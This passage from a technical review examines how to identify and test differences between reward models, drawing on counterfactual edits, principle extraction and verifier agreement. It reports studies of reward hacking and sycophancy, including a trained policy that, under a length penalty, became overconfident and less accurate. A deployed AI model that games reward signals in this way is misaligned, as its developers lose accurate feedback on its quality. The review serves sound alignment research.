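McNemar's test shows that the 55 to 15 split is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that lists caused it. Responses with lists also tend to be longer, have more headings and cover more points.

Suppose the response with the list is the longer one in 400 of the 500 pairs, and that A ignores lists but picks the longer response 70% of the time. A would then pick the list in 280 of those 400 pairs and in 30 of the other 100, for a total of 310, which is the observed number. If B also ignored lists but picked the longer response 57% of the time, it would pick the list in about 270 pairs. The whole difference could therefore come from length.

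The 100 pairs in which the shorter response has the list can separate the two explanations. If only length matters, A should pick the list less often than B in these pairs, about 30 times compared with 43. If lists matter, A should still pick it more often than B.

A regression makes the same comparison using all the pairs. For each pair, take A's score gap and B's score gap, each divided by its standard deviation, and subtract. Call the result d and fit

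d = β₁ × (difference in lists) + β₂ × (difference in length) + error

Here β₁ estimates how much more A favours a list when both responses are equally long. Movva and colleagues include length in their regressions for this reason, though they fit one dataset at a time.

Regression takes little compute and uses natural responses, but it can only control for attributes that somebody has thought to measure. It also needs pairs in which the attributes don't occur together. If the list were in the longer response in 490 of the 500 pairs, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the other ten. Controlling for one attribute can also remove part of another. More detailed responses are usually longer because of the details, so holding length constant removes some of the detail too.

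Counterfactual pairs avoid the need to measure every other property of the text. A rewriter turns a paragraph into a list, for example, and both models score the two versions. Any property that the edit leaves unchanged cancels out. But the rewriter may also remove linking words, shorten sentences or drop a qualification.

Wang and colleagues tell their rewriters to keep the length and content the same, and tell the proposer to avoid attributes that would need large edits. Using three rewriters guards against the habits of any one of them, but not against changes they would all make, such as lengthening a one-line refusal by adding a safety warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an attribute is fully separate from other changes.

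In 2024, Reber and colleagues proposed a further correction, which He and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. The rewriter edits each response twice, first to add the attribute and then to remove it, and the researcher compares the two rewrites. If the rewriter polishes every text it edits, both rewrites will have that polish.

### What else an edit can change

RewardExplainer (He and colleagues) makes its edits more carefully than most methods. Before editing, a language model looks for the attribute in each response and copies out a few short phrases that show it. The method keeps the attribute only if it is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other. The rewriter then edits around those phrases, with instructions not to fix mistakes or improve the response in other ways.

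Two judges rated edits to 50 pairs of responses from 1 to 10 on how well they made the intended change while changing little else. For edits that removed an attribute, this procedure scored 9.3 and 9.2, while simply asking a model to remove it scored 8.0 and 8.4. For edits that added an attribute, the two methods scored about the same. One of the judges, GPT-5 mini, had also written the edits, so the other judge's scores are better evidence.

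Even so, in two of the three examples the paper presents as representative, the edit changes more than its label suggests. In one, the user asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response mentioned that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" and also that they cannot fly. The attribute was answering directly before giving context, so the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also gave a clear, correct answer to a response that had contradicted itself, which may be why the reward rose.

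In the other case, the attribute was an invitation for the user to say which kind of wave they meant. The original response ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and replacing that question with the invitation raised the reward by 2.47. Deleting a similar invitation from the better response lowered its reward by only 0.31, so much of the 2.47 increase probably came from removing the question about the moon.

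Both examples count as successes because the test checks only whether the reward moved in the right direction. A stricter test would report the smaller of the two effects, or require both to exceed the effect of an unrelated edit of the same size.

Comparing two reward models on the same edits cancels only the flaws that affect both equally. If A rewards correctness more than B does, the cattle edit would raise A's score more than B's, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that A rewards direct answers more.

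### Training an explainer on the results of edits

The two-way edit test is expensive to run on every explanation. He and colleagues use its results to train a model that can write better explanations in the first place:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model with 4 to 12 billion parameters learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model then writes four sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and a further step merges those that mean the same thing.
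3. The two edits show which explanations pass, and DPO training favours these over an equal number that failed.

The finished explainer reads a pair and writes its explanations without editing. He and colleagues trained one explainer for each of three reward models and tested each on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. They also had a judge that couldn't see the rewards pick the response that better fit each explanation. The table shows the results for the smallest explainer. Each cell gives the share of explanations for which the judge picked the higher-scoring response, then the share that passed both edit tests.

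| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 75%, 36% | 74%, 32% | 92%, 48% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 79%, 35% | 61%, 27% | 86%, 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 77%, 38% | 78%, 38% | 87%, 43% |

Training clearly helped, and the two figures in each cell suggest that it helped in two ways. An explanation has to be true of the pair before it can identify what the reward model responded to. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough estimate of how often an explanation that fits the pair also holds up under the edits. The results are 48%, 44% and 50% for GPT-4o, and 53%, 48% and 49% for the trained explainer. By this estimate, about half or more of the trained explainer's lead comes from describing the responses correctly, and for RM-Mistral nearly all of it does.

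The explainer's lead over GPT-4o is unlikely to be luck. For RM-Mistral, He and colleagues trained the explainer with three different random seeds and compared each version with GPT-4o on the same 300 pairs. The three versions passed both edit tests 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. A paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 300 pairs at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference, gave a 95% interval for each version, and none of the three included zero.

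Open-ended explanations also did much better than attributes chosen from a fixed list. When GPT-4o picked three attributes per pair from the 15 that Jiang, Bewley and colleagues had used, only 19% to 23% passed both tests.

In one published example, the user asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. Both responses are wrong, but the higher-scoring one works through the problem step by step and arrives at 24, while the lower-scoring one just answers 4. The explainer suggested that the reward model favoured step-by-step working, and this explanation passed both tests, with changes of +1.3 and −3.6.

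An explanation that holds for one pair may fail as a general description. For RM-Mistral, He and colleagues grouped the explanations from 100 pairs into 15 broader preferences, including one for plain answers with little digression and another for answers that go beyond the question into background and wider implications. Each may be right for some prompts, but together they don't predict whether a short answer or a wide-ranging one will win. Each therefore needs a test on new prompts that also shows which prompts it applies to.

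He and colleagues also tried to correct faults that the explainer had found. They kept explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o then made new training pairs by adding the suspect attribute to rejected responses. If the explanations were right, training on these pairs should reduce the fault. On one benchmark of such faults, RM-Mistral improved from 70.2% to 78.7% with the new pairs and to 76.2% with ordinary preference data instead. On a second benchmark, it improved from 69.0% to 74.5% with the new pairs and to 70.1% with ordinary data. The new pairs therefore account for most of the gain only on the second benchmark. For the Skywork model, they made almost no difference on either benchmark.

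### A pattern in the data may not be in the model

A preference dataset can contain a strong pattern that a model trained on it never learns. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore tests separately whether the data contains a pattern and whether the model has learned it. It studies text classifiers, mainly ones that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither.

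The first stage uses only the data. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, so checking a pattern gives the same answer every time. One pattern is that the two sentences in an example share more than half their words, and another is that the second sentence contains "no" or "never". A pattern has to be associated with a label in one part of the data, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and again in a held-out part. The search kept ten of the 625 initial candidates.

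The second stage tests whether the model uses the pattern. GPT-4o edits the sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The pattern counts as used if the edit lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits, half of them from a second task, and found that 94 kept the correct label.

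Of the ten patterns, the BERT model used nine and the RoBERTa model six. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that RoBERTa is immune to the other three that affect BERT. This conclusion rests on the same kind of comparison as "significant for A but not for B". For one of the three patterns, the reported p-values are 0.0025 for BERT and 0.91 for RoBERTa, which is fairly convincing evidence of a difference. For another, they are 0.001 and 0.099, and both models' predictions moved in the same direction. Because both models were tested on the same edited sentences, the difference could be tested directly by subtracting one model's change in prediction from the other's on each sentence.

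The pattern with the strongest association in the data pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava did not confirm that either model uses it, and they take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. However, they had only 27 usable examples and estimated a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average change, 7.4 percentage points, was larger than for two of the patterns they confirmed in BERT. It would be safer to call this result inconclusive.

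On two collections of film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns affected the model's judgement of whether a review was positive or negative, even though words like "terrible" were strongly associated with negative reviews. The edits had to keep each review just as negative, so the model still had plenty of other evidence. The result shows that the model didn't depend on those particular words. Similarly, if a rewriter turns a bulleted list into a numbered one and a reward model's score stays the same, the model may still favour lists.

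Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stage on RewardBench 2, looking for patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses. In the Focus domain, the odds of rejection were 6.4 times as high for responses over 300 words. In the safety domain, apologies were much more common among chosen responses. Ravuru and Srivastava describe such findings as known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model for them. The results describe how the benchmark's responses differ, and the Focus result is the opposite of the usual reward-model bias, which favors long responses.

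In the domain on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived correction for multiple testing. Without the correction, testing 95 patterns that reflect no real difference at the 5% level would produce about five false findings, so the empty list suggests that the filter works. The chosen and rejected responses may still differ, because correctness in this domain depends on the instruction, and a simple pattern may be unable to express that.

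Requiring every pattern to be a line of code rules out attributes such as tone. When several patterns occur in one text, the rewriter removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each contributes. The measured change would likewise combine two effects if a rewriter shortened a response while removing its list.

### How many disagreements does a description explain?

The hypothesis about lists passed a strict test, but it applies to only 70 of the 200 pairs on which A and B disagree. In the other 130, either both responses have a list or neither does.

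One way to measure this is to ask how many held-out disagreements a set of hypotheses can predict. Each hypothesis names the response that A should prefer, and B must prefer the other. Let c be the share of disagreements on which the hypotheses make a prediction, and a the share of those predictions that are right. If a coin toss decides the rest, the share predicted correctly is

c × a + (1 − c) / 2

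For lists, c = 70/200 = 0.35 and a = 55/70 = 0.79, which gives an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. So a difference with a p-value of 2 in a million improves accuracy by only ten percentage points.

Researchers should judge a second hypothesis only by how much it improves on the first. Suppose the second hypothesis is that A refuses dangerous requests more often, and that it applies to 40 of the remaining 130 disagreements and is right on 34. With random guesses on the other 90, the two hypotheses together would be right on 55 + 34 + 45 = 134 of 200, or 67%. A hypothesis about headings might do just as well when tested alone but add almost nothing to one about lists, because headings and lists tend to occur in the same responses. When hypotheses make opposite predictions about a pair, the researcher can weigh them with the same kind of classifier that checks a pooled list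 for gaps.

No set of hypotheses is likely to predict all the disagreements, because some are near-ties. The researcher can estimate how many by training A again on the same data with a different random seed. If the two copies of A disagree on 120 of the 1,000 pairs, many of the 200 disagreements between A and B are probably accidental too, so predicting 67% of them might be a good result.

### Comparisons with a known answer

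The developer usually wants to know what the new data or training method changed. McNemar's test treats A and B as fixed, so it tests whether their difference would appear on new preference pairs, not whether it would appear again if the developer retrained both models. Two reward models that differ only in random seed are also useful as a baseline here, because they show what differences can arise without any change in data or training method.

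Suppose three training runs of version A pick the list in 62%, 57% and 60% of pairs, and three runs of version B in 54%, 60% and 56%. The first runs differ by 8 points, as in the example, and that difference is real for those two models. But the ranges overlap, so there is little reason to attribute it to the change in version. The difference still matters if the developer plans to use these two models. But for measuring the effect of the new data, each training run counts as only one observation, however many pairs it scores.

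Eisenstein and colleagues trained the kind of reward models this baseline needs, but didn't describe their differences in words. No published study seems to have run a description method on two reward models that differ only in seed. The closest evidence is from Ravuru and Srivastava, who trained each classifier with three seeds and got the same verdict on each of the ten patterns every time. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training. But all the runs used the same edited sentences, so the contrast could still come from the choice of sentences.

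Another control, which requires no extra training, is to swap the names of the two models with probability 1/2 for each disagreement, then run the whole search and the final test. Any hypothesis that passes must be false. With a Bonferroni correction at 5%, at most about one shuffled run in 20 should produce a passing hypothesis. If more do, the procedure has a flaw, such as prompts that appear in both the search data and the held-out data.

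These controls detect false findings but not missed ones. Detecting missed findings requires a pair of models with a planted difference. Wang and colleagues planted one by adding a bonus to a reward model's scores, but used it to test only the proposer. Zhong and colleagues tested a complete system on collections of text, where the share of one collection that had the relevant property ranged from 60% to 100%.

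A difference created by training is more realistic than a score bonus, which changes nothing else. A researcher could train one reward model on the original LMArena data and another on a copy with the labels on refusals swapped, as Movva and colleagues did to make a safer reward model. The second model would learn to favour refusals, and perhaps also short answers and apologies, which often accompany refusals. A good method should list the preference for refusals first and identify the others as side effects. It should also find the difference when only a few hundred labels have changed.

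## Does a written description mean the same to another language model?

Most of the tests described so far depend on a language model to decide which response has more of an attribute. A difference between reward models A and B could therefore pass every test and then disappear when someone repeats the work with a newer verifier that interprets the same words differently. Clifford and colleagues studied this problem in the lists of principles that Inverse Constitutional AI extracts from preference data. They argue that such a list doesn't fully describe how people chose, because a model still has to interpret the principles and combine them into a decision.

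### From principles to a choice

Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three jobs. The discoverer, which is the proposer under another name, reads labeled pairs and suggests principles. The annotator, or verifier, applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle doesn't apply. The executor then makes one choice per pair. A principle's *coverage* is the share of pairs on which it votes, the same quantity as the relevance that Findeis and colleagues measured. Its *accuracy* is the share of those votes that match the people's choices. Two more quantities describe the executors:

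reconstruction accuracy = pairs on which the executor matches the people's choices / all pairs

inter-executor agreement = pairs on which two executors make the same choice / all pairs

The executor matters because principles can conflict. Suppose a list has two principles, "choose the more concise response" and "choose the response that answers every part of the question". A user asks three things about a visa application. One response answers two of them in 40 words, and the other answers all three in 150. Each principle favors a different response, so a majority vote is tied. A priority vote follows the applicable principle with the highest accuracy on earlier pairs, so it picks the complete answer if the completeness principle was more accurate. A judge that reads both principles has no set rule for choosing between them, so two judges may pick different responses.

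Reward models that weight the same attributes differently, like the two that disagreed about specific and insightful plans, could therefore share a description. They would still differ in how accurately each principle predicts their choices. Suppose the principles favoring complete and concise responses conflict on 300 of 1,000 pairs. Model A always prefers the complete response on those 300 and model B the concise one, while both models follow both principles on the other 700. The completeness principle then predicts all 1,000 of A's choices but only 700 of B's, and the concision principle predicts all 1,000 of B's but only 700 of A's.

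### One list, several executors

Clifford and colleagues ran the method with six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5.4-nano, on each of three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena). They kept 30 principles from each search, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. They then gave the same principles to different executors and compared their choices on held-out pairs. The table shows the averages. ICAI+ is their refined version of the search, explained below.

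| Executor | Accuracy, original search | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, original search | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote made different choices on 26.6% of pairs. The judge was 3.8 points more accurate, so it must have been right and the vote wrong on about 15.2% of all pairs, and the reverse on about 11.4%. Whatever the judge adds to the written principles improves accuracy only slightly over counting votes.

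Some of this disagreement comes from a lack of votes. Each original principle applied to only about 14% of the training pairs on average, so 30 principles give about four votes per pair. Ties must be common with so few votes, and the majority vote breaks them by picking whichever response comes first. A judge can instead fall back on its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues don't report how well each judge does without any principles, so it's unclear how much of the judge's 64.5% comes from the principles.

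The single decision tree did worst, and the paper gives a mathematical reason. A tree tests one principle at a time and ends in a leaf that determines the choice. With d principles (d odd), a leaf guarantees the majority choice only if the path to it includes at least (d + 1)/2 votes that agree. Each such leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the 2^(d−1) vote patterns in which the first response wins, so the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves. For 29 principles this is 16,384 leaves, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to learn a priority order even if the people who made the choices weighed many things at once.

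### Refining the principles

ICAI+ changes only how the search finds its principles:

1. The proposer suggests principles from labeled pairs, as before.
2. The verifier applies each one to up to 100 labeled training pairs.
3. The search drops a principle if its coverage is below 2% or 4%, depending on the model, or if its accuracy is below about 55%.
4. If the accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, the proposer sees pairs on which the principle was right and pairs on which it was wrong. It rewrites the principle to be clearer or to allow exceptions, and the new version goes through the same tests.
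5. The search continues until it has 50 principles.

One refined principle favours concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity. This wording explicitly resolves one kind of conflict between concision and completeness. But the verifier can apply such an exception only if it has the user's prompt, and the published verifier template, unlike the judge's, has no separate field for it.

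Average coverage on the training pairs rose from about 14% to 51%. The majority vote's accuracy improved in 16 of the 18 combinations and came within a point of the judge's. Their agreement rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, although each figure has a margin of about four points. Part of the gain probably comes from having more votes and fewer ties. But rewriting also helped by itself, since rewritten principles did better than an equal number that had passed the same filters unchanged.

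The filters could also remove rare preferences. The search can drop a principle after five votes, and a principle that is right 65% of the time has about a 24% chance of getting two or fewer of them right. A developer looking for a rare difference, for example in how two datasets treat refusals, should test more pairs before dropping a principle.

### Different lists for the same data

The two lists mentioned earlier, which predicted PRISM's choices with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy, came from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's list is about relationships, understanding the user's concerns and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's includes cashflow advice, detailed cleaning steps and not recommending a series the user has already read. The pair shows that lists with different content can predict about equally well, but not how often this happens, because Clifford and colleagues picked it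 for its matching accuracies.

Those accuracies come from judges. With a majority vote, DeepSeek's list reached 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. With a single decision tree, they reached 64.0% and 52.2%. So the lists weren't equally good descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini's judge seems to have made up for a weaker list. Advice about cashflow, for example, would help a judge in few conversations about religion or politics.

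If DeepSeek described one dataset and GPT-4o-mini described another, a reader would naturally conclude that the first dataset's annotators valued empathy and the second's valued practical tips, even if the datasets were identical. A difference between two descriptions is therefore weak evidence of a difference between what they describe. Using the same proposer for both rules out differences between proposers as an explanation, but the descriptions could still vary between runs, as ARGO's rubrics do.

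### When the verifier changes

To test whether models interpret principles the same way, Clifford and colleagues had all six models vote on the same 60 principles from the original search. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both voted that it did, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, which its tables list as the figure for ICAI+.) Repeated runs of a single model agreed on 80.5% of such votes, even at the least random setting.

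About 70% of the disagreement between models would therefore have occurred with one model run twice. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement, which is about 75% among the other five. The instructions may add to the disagreement too, because they tell the verifier to be decisive and pick the better fit when uncertain, which turns doubtful cases into votes. ICAI+ barely helped here. Agreement on the favoured response rose to 73.0%, but agreement on whether a principle applies fell to 80.9%.

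Verifier errors change the size of a measured preference in a predictable way. If the verifier identifies the response with more of an attribute correctly with probability q, and its errors are random, then

measured κ = (2q − 1) × true κ

Suppose annotators have a true κ of 0.40 for formality in both the old and new versions of a dataset. A verifier with q = 0.95 measures 0.36 on the old version, and a different verifier with q = 0.75 measures 0.20 on the new one. The change of verifier alone makes the preference appear to have nearly halved.

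Real verifiers can differ by more than this. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues compared the responses of ten language models with GPT-4o's, using first Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The table shows the strength of three traits in two of the ten models.

| Trait | Verifier | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| More casual language | Gemini | 0.12 | 0.03 |
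| More casual language | Claude | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| More formal language | Gemini | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| More formal language | Claude | −0.26 | −0.67 |
| More bold and italics | Gemini | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| More bold and italics | Claude | 0.62 | −0.64 |

With Gemini as the verifier, GPT-5.1-Chat is rated slightly less casual than GPT-5-Chat, but with Claude it is rated much more casual. Both rated it less formal, so they probably differ on how relaxed a response has to be to count as "casual". Using the same verifier for both versions makes the comparison fair, but the direction of the change in casualness still depends on the verifier. The change in the use of bold and italics is large with either one.

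Disagreements this serious are uncommon. When both verifiers found a significant result, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. They also ranked the ten models similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.83, where sampling noise alone would have limited it to about 0.93. On average, each verifier found slightly more of the traits in its own family's models, but Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether this is favouritism or a different reading of the words.

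Descriptions of abstract values are harder to apply consistently than descriptions of formatting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into rules and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

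Requiring all five models to agree is a strict standard. If each model independently departs from the usual reading 13% of the time, at least one will disagree in about half the cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Even so, a developer who reads that one dataset favours responses "for humanity's benefit" learns little about which responses those are.

### Do people agree with the verifier?

Descriptions are written for people, so the verifier should also apply the words as people would. The 101 pairs mentioned earlier cover ten traits. Two of the researchers behind *Feedback Forensics* labeled them without seeing the verifier's answers. When a researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash both thought a trait separated the responses, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average. The two researchers agreed with each other equally often.

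Agreement varied widely around the average, depending on the trait. The verifier matched the people on 95% of choices about verbosity but only 64% of those about factual correctness. For factual correctness, guessing would give 50%, and the two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. A finding that annotators favour "more factually correct" responses therefore needs more caution than one about length.

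People and the verifier agreed less often, about 80% of the time, on whether a trait separated the responses at all. The two people found this difficult too, and for politeness their agreement with each other was barely better than chance (κ = 0.09).

Findeis and colleagues also tried asking the verifier several times and counting a trait only if the answers were unanimous. This raised agreement on the choice of response to 95%, partly because it excludes doubtful pairs. The human labels also exclude some doubtful pairs, since a trait counts as irrelevant when the two annotators pick opposite responses. Both the original figure and the 95% therefore describe the clearer cases. The two annotators also helped build the toolkit, so they may interpret its trait names more similarly than outsiders would.

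### Making a description easier to reuse

Written descriptions can still be useful for comparison. If the same verifier labels both sides, random errors shrink a real difference but don't reverse it. With q = 0.85, for example, true κ values of 0.50 and 0.20 become 0.35 and 0.14. Errors that affect one side more can make the comparison misleading, as when the verifier mistakes long answers for correct ones and only one dataset has many long answers.

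The verifier's instructions have to stay the same too. In their small MultiPref test, Findeis and colleagues measured traits from the fixed list with both VibeCheck and their own toolkit, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for both. On the experts' labels, the score for verbosity was zero with VibeCheck and 0.23 with their toolkit. A developer who has to replace a verifier should therefore also run the new one on the old version, rather than subtract new figures from archived ones.

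A second verifier from another model family can show which findings depend on the first. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studies how the choice of model and settings affects conclusions drawn from annotated data. It found that someone free to pick the configuration could reverse the direction of a true effect in 68.3% of cases. Requiring the same result from several configurations made this harder. The paper recommends choosing the configurations in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

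A transparent executor, such as a majority vote, lets a reader trace each choice to particular votes. After ICAI+, using one lowered accuracy by less than a point on average. Many comparisons don't need an executor. For example, measuring D for one attribute requires edited responses and two reward models, but no rule for combining attributes. If simple code can detect the attribute, as it can for bulleted lists, the verifier's interpretation isn't a problem either.

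For attributes that code can't detect, the description can include guidance on how to interpret it. He, Nadeem and colleagues took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told all the judges to interpret them by the same method, such as reading the rule narrowly. This generally reduced disagreement, although only a few of the 12 methods they tried did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

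*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for adding decided cases to a constitution's principles, as courts use precedents. For a reward model, the cases could be preference pairs labeled with the model's choice and the verifier's vote, including some on which the principles conflict. A few pairs like the visa example would show whether "concise" means the shortest answer or the shortest complete one. To test whether the examples help, a researcher could give a new verifier the description with and without them, and see which version brings its votes on other pairs closer to the original verifier's.

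## How are stated differences used to compare versions, and do they carry over to trained models?

Developers retrain reward models as they collect new labels and find faults. Before using a new version to train a policy, they can describe how its preferences differ from the old version's. But users interact only with the policy, which doesn't always change in the way the reward model did.

### A procedure for two versions

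The methods in the earlier sections fit together into five steps:

1. Choose a set of preference pairs and split it by prompt into a search half and a test half. Choose a verifier and its instructions, and keep all of these the same for later versions. Write down what the new version should change.
2. Score every pair with both versions. If possible, also score them with a second copy of the old version, trained on the same data with a different random seed.
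3. Show a proposer the disagreements from the search half and collect hypotheses about what each version favours more. Add a few standard attributes, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user.
4. Test each hypothesis on the test half, using a paired test.
5. Sort the disagreements in the test half into those that an intended change explains, those that an unintended change explains, and those that nothing explains.

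In the running example, A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000 held-out pairs. Suppose A is the new version, and its developer added data to make it favour refusals of dangerous requests.

| Group | Hypothesis | Disagreements covered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | A favours refusing dangerous requests more | 40 | 34 |
| Unintended | A favours lists more | 70 | 55 |
| Unexplained | None | 90 | |

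Many of the 90 unexplained pairs may be accidents of training, and the second copy of the old version helps estimate how many. The developer should still read the pairs on which both versions have large score gaps. If an intended change fails the test, that suggests the new data didn't work.

A change that never reverses a choice produces no disagreements, so the developer should also score edited responses with both versions and calculate D for the most important attributes. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that rubrics could similarly track how a reward model's preferences shift as its data changes.

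### Changing the data and measuring the result

A description is more convincing if acting on it produces the expected change. Movva and colleagues did this with their copies of the LMArena data, in which they had reversed the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained one small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, on the original labels and others on the copies.

The original reward model was right 8.9% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised its accuracy to 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points (written as "37%" in the paper's summary). Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

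So the description identified a real fault, and changing a fairly small number of labels repaired much of it, but the new reward model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. A useful control would reverse 1,000 pairs found by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". If this worked equally well, the developer would need only the description, not the feature behind it. The developer should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a reward model trained to favour refusals may favour them there too. The experiment didn't train a policy with the new reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a policy would become.

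LMArena also uses its votes to rank language models, and the relabelled votes gave a different ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%. The scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

He and colleagues tested their correction, which adds suspected biases to rejected responses, on three reward models. Each cell below lists a model's accuracy before further training, after training on ordinary preference data, and after training on an equal number of targeted pairs.

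| Reward model | RewardHackBench, overall | RewardHackBench, sycophancy | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 68.6, 66.2, 72.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 77.6, 72.4, 78.6 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 79.5, 76.2, 77.1 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

RewardHackBench tests whether superficial tricks can mislead a reward model, and JudgeBench tests its general ability. The targeted pairs gave the best overall score on RewardHackBench for all three models, though ordinary data produced more than half of each gain. On a second bias test, FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with the targeted pairs and to 65.1% with ordinary data. JudgeBench scores hardly changed, with small losses for RM-Mistral and Skywork.

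The sycophancy column shows why an overall score is not enough to compare versions. Ordinary data improved every model overall but made every model worse at resisting sycophancy. The percentages are consistent with a category of 210 questions, so the losses would be 5, 11 and 7 questions. None of these would be strong evidence alone, but all three models got worse. The targeted pairs more than reversed the loss for two models and recovered only part of it for Skywork.

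### Fixing one bias can create another

A correction can also work as intended on the reward and still harm the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the same Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found the triple spaces. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from its score:

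new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies for each value of λ. The table compares the averages with no penalty and with the largest one.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of response, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

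The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also stated more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Neither its multiple-choice accuracy nor its sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty hadn't changed either confidence or trivia accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain these two changes.

The old and new rewards differ only in how they treat length, so a perfect description of the difference would include the new penalty on long responses but not the overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by the connections between attributes. Hedges make a response longer, and reward models tend to score confident text higher, so under a length penalty, dropping hedges raises the policy's reward in two ways. The loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work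 something out. Penalising confidence as well as length, and checking whether accuracy recovers, would help separate the two explanations.

They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. The proof constructs four starting policies that give identical results on the fixed set but different outcomes after training. The outcomes can differ because the trained policy depends on the starting policy as well as the reward, and the fixed set contains no information about the starting policy.

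Lamparth and colleagues, for example, applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models. Over all the responses in one benchmark, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The correlation within prompts is the one that matters for training, because training compares a policy's responses only with others to the same prompt.

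None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, researchers had tested a policy and found an improvement, but hadn't tracked a stated list of other biases. The paper recommends using the corrected reward for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different families, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. Those measurements can't detect a shift to a fourth attribute, so a developer should repeat the open search after each fix and include responses from the newly trained policy.

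### Do differences in the data reappear in the policy?

Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether editing a rubric to remove an unwanted preference would improve a policy. They call for experiments that train policies against edited rubrics. For preference datasets, *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) provides some direct evidence.

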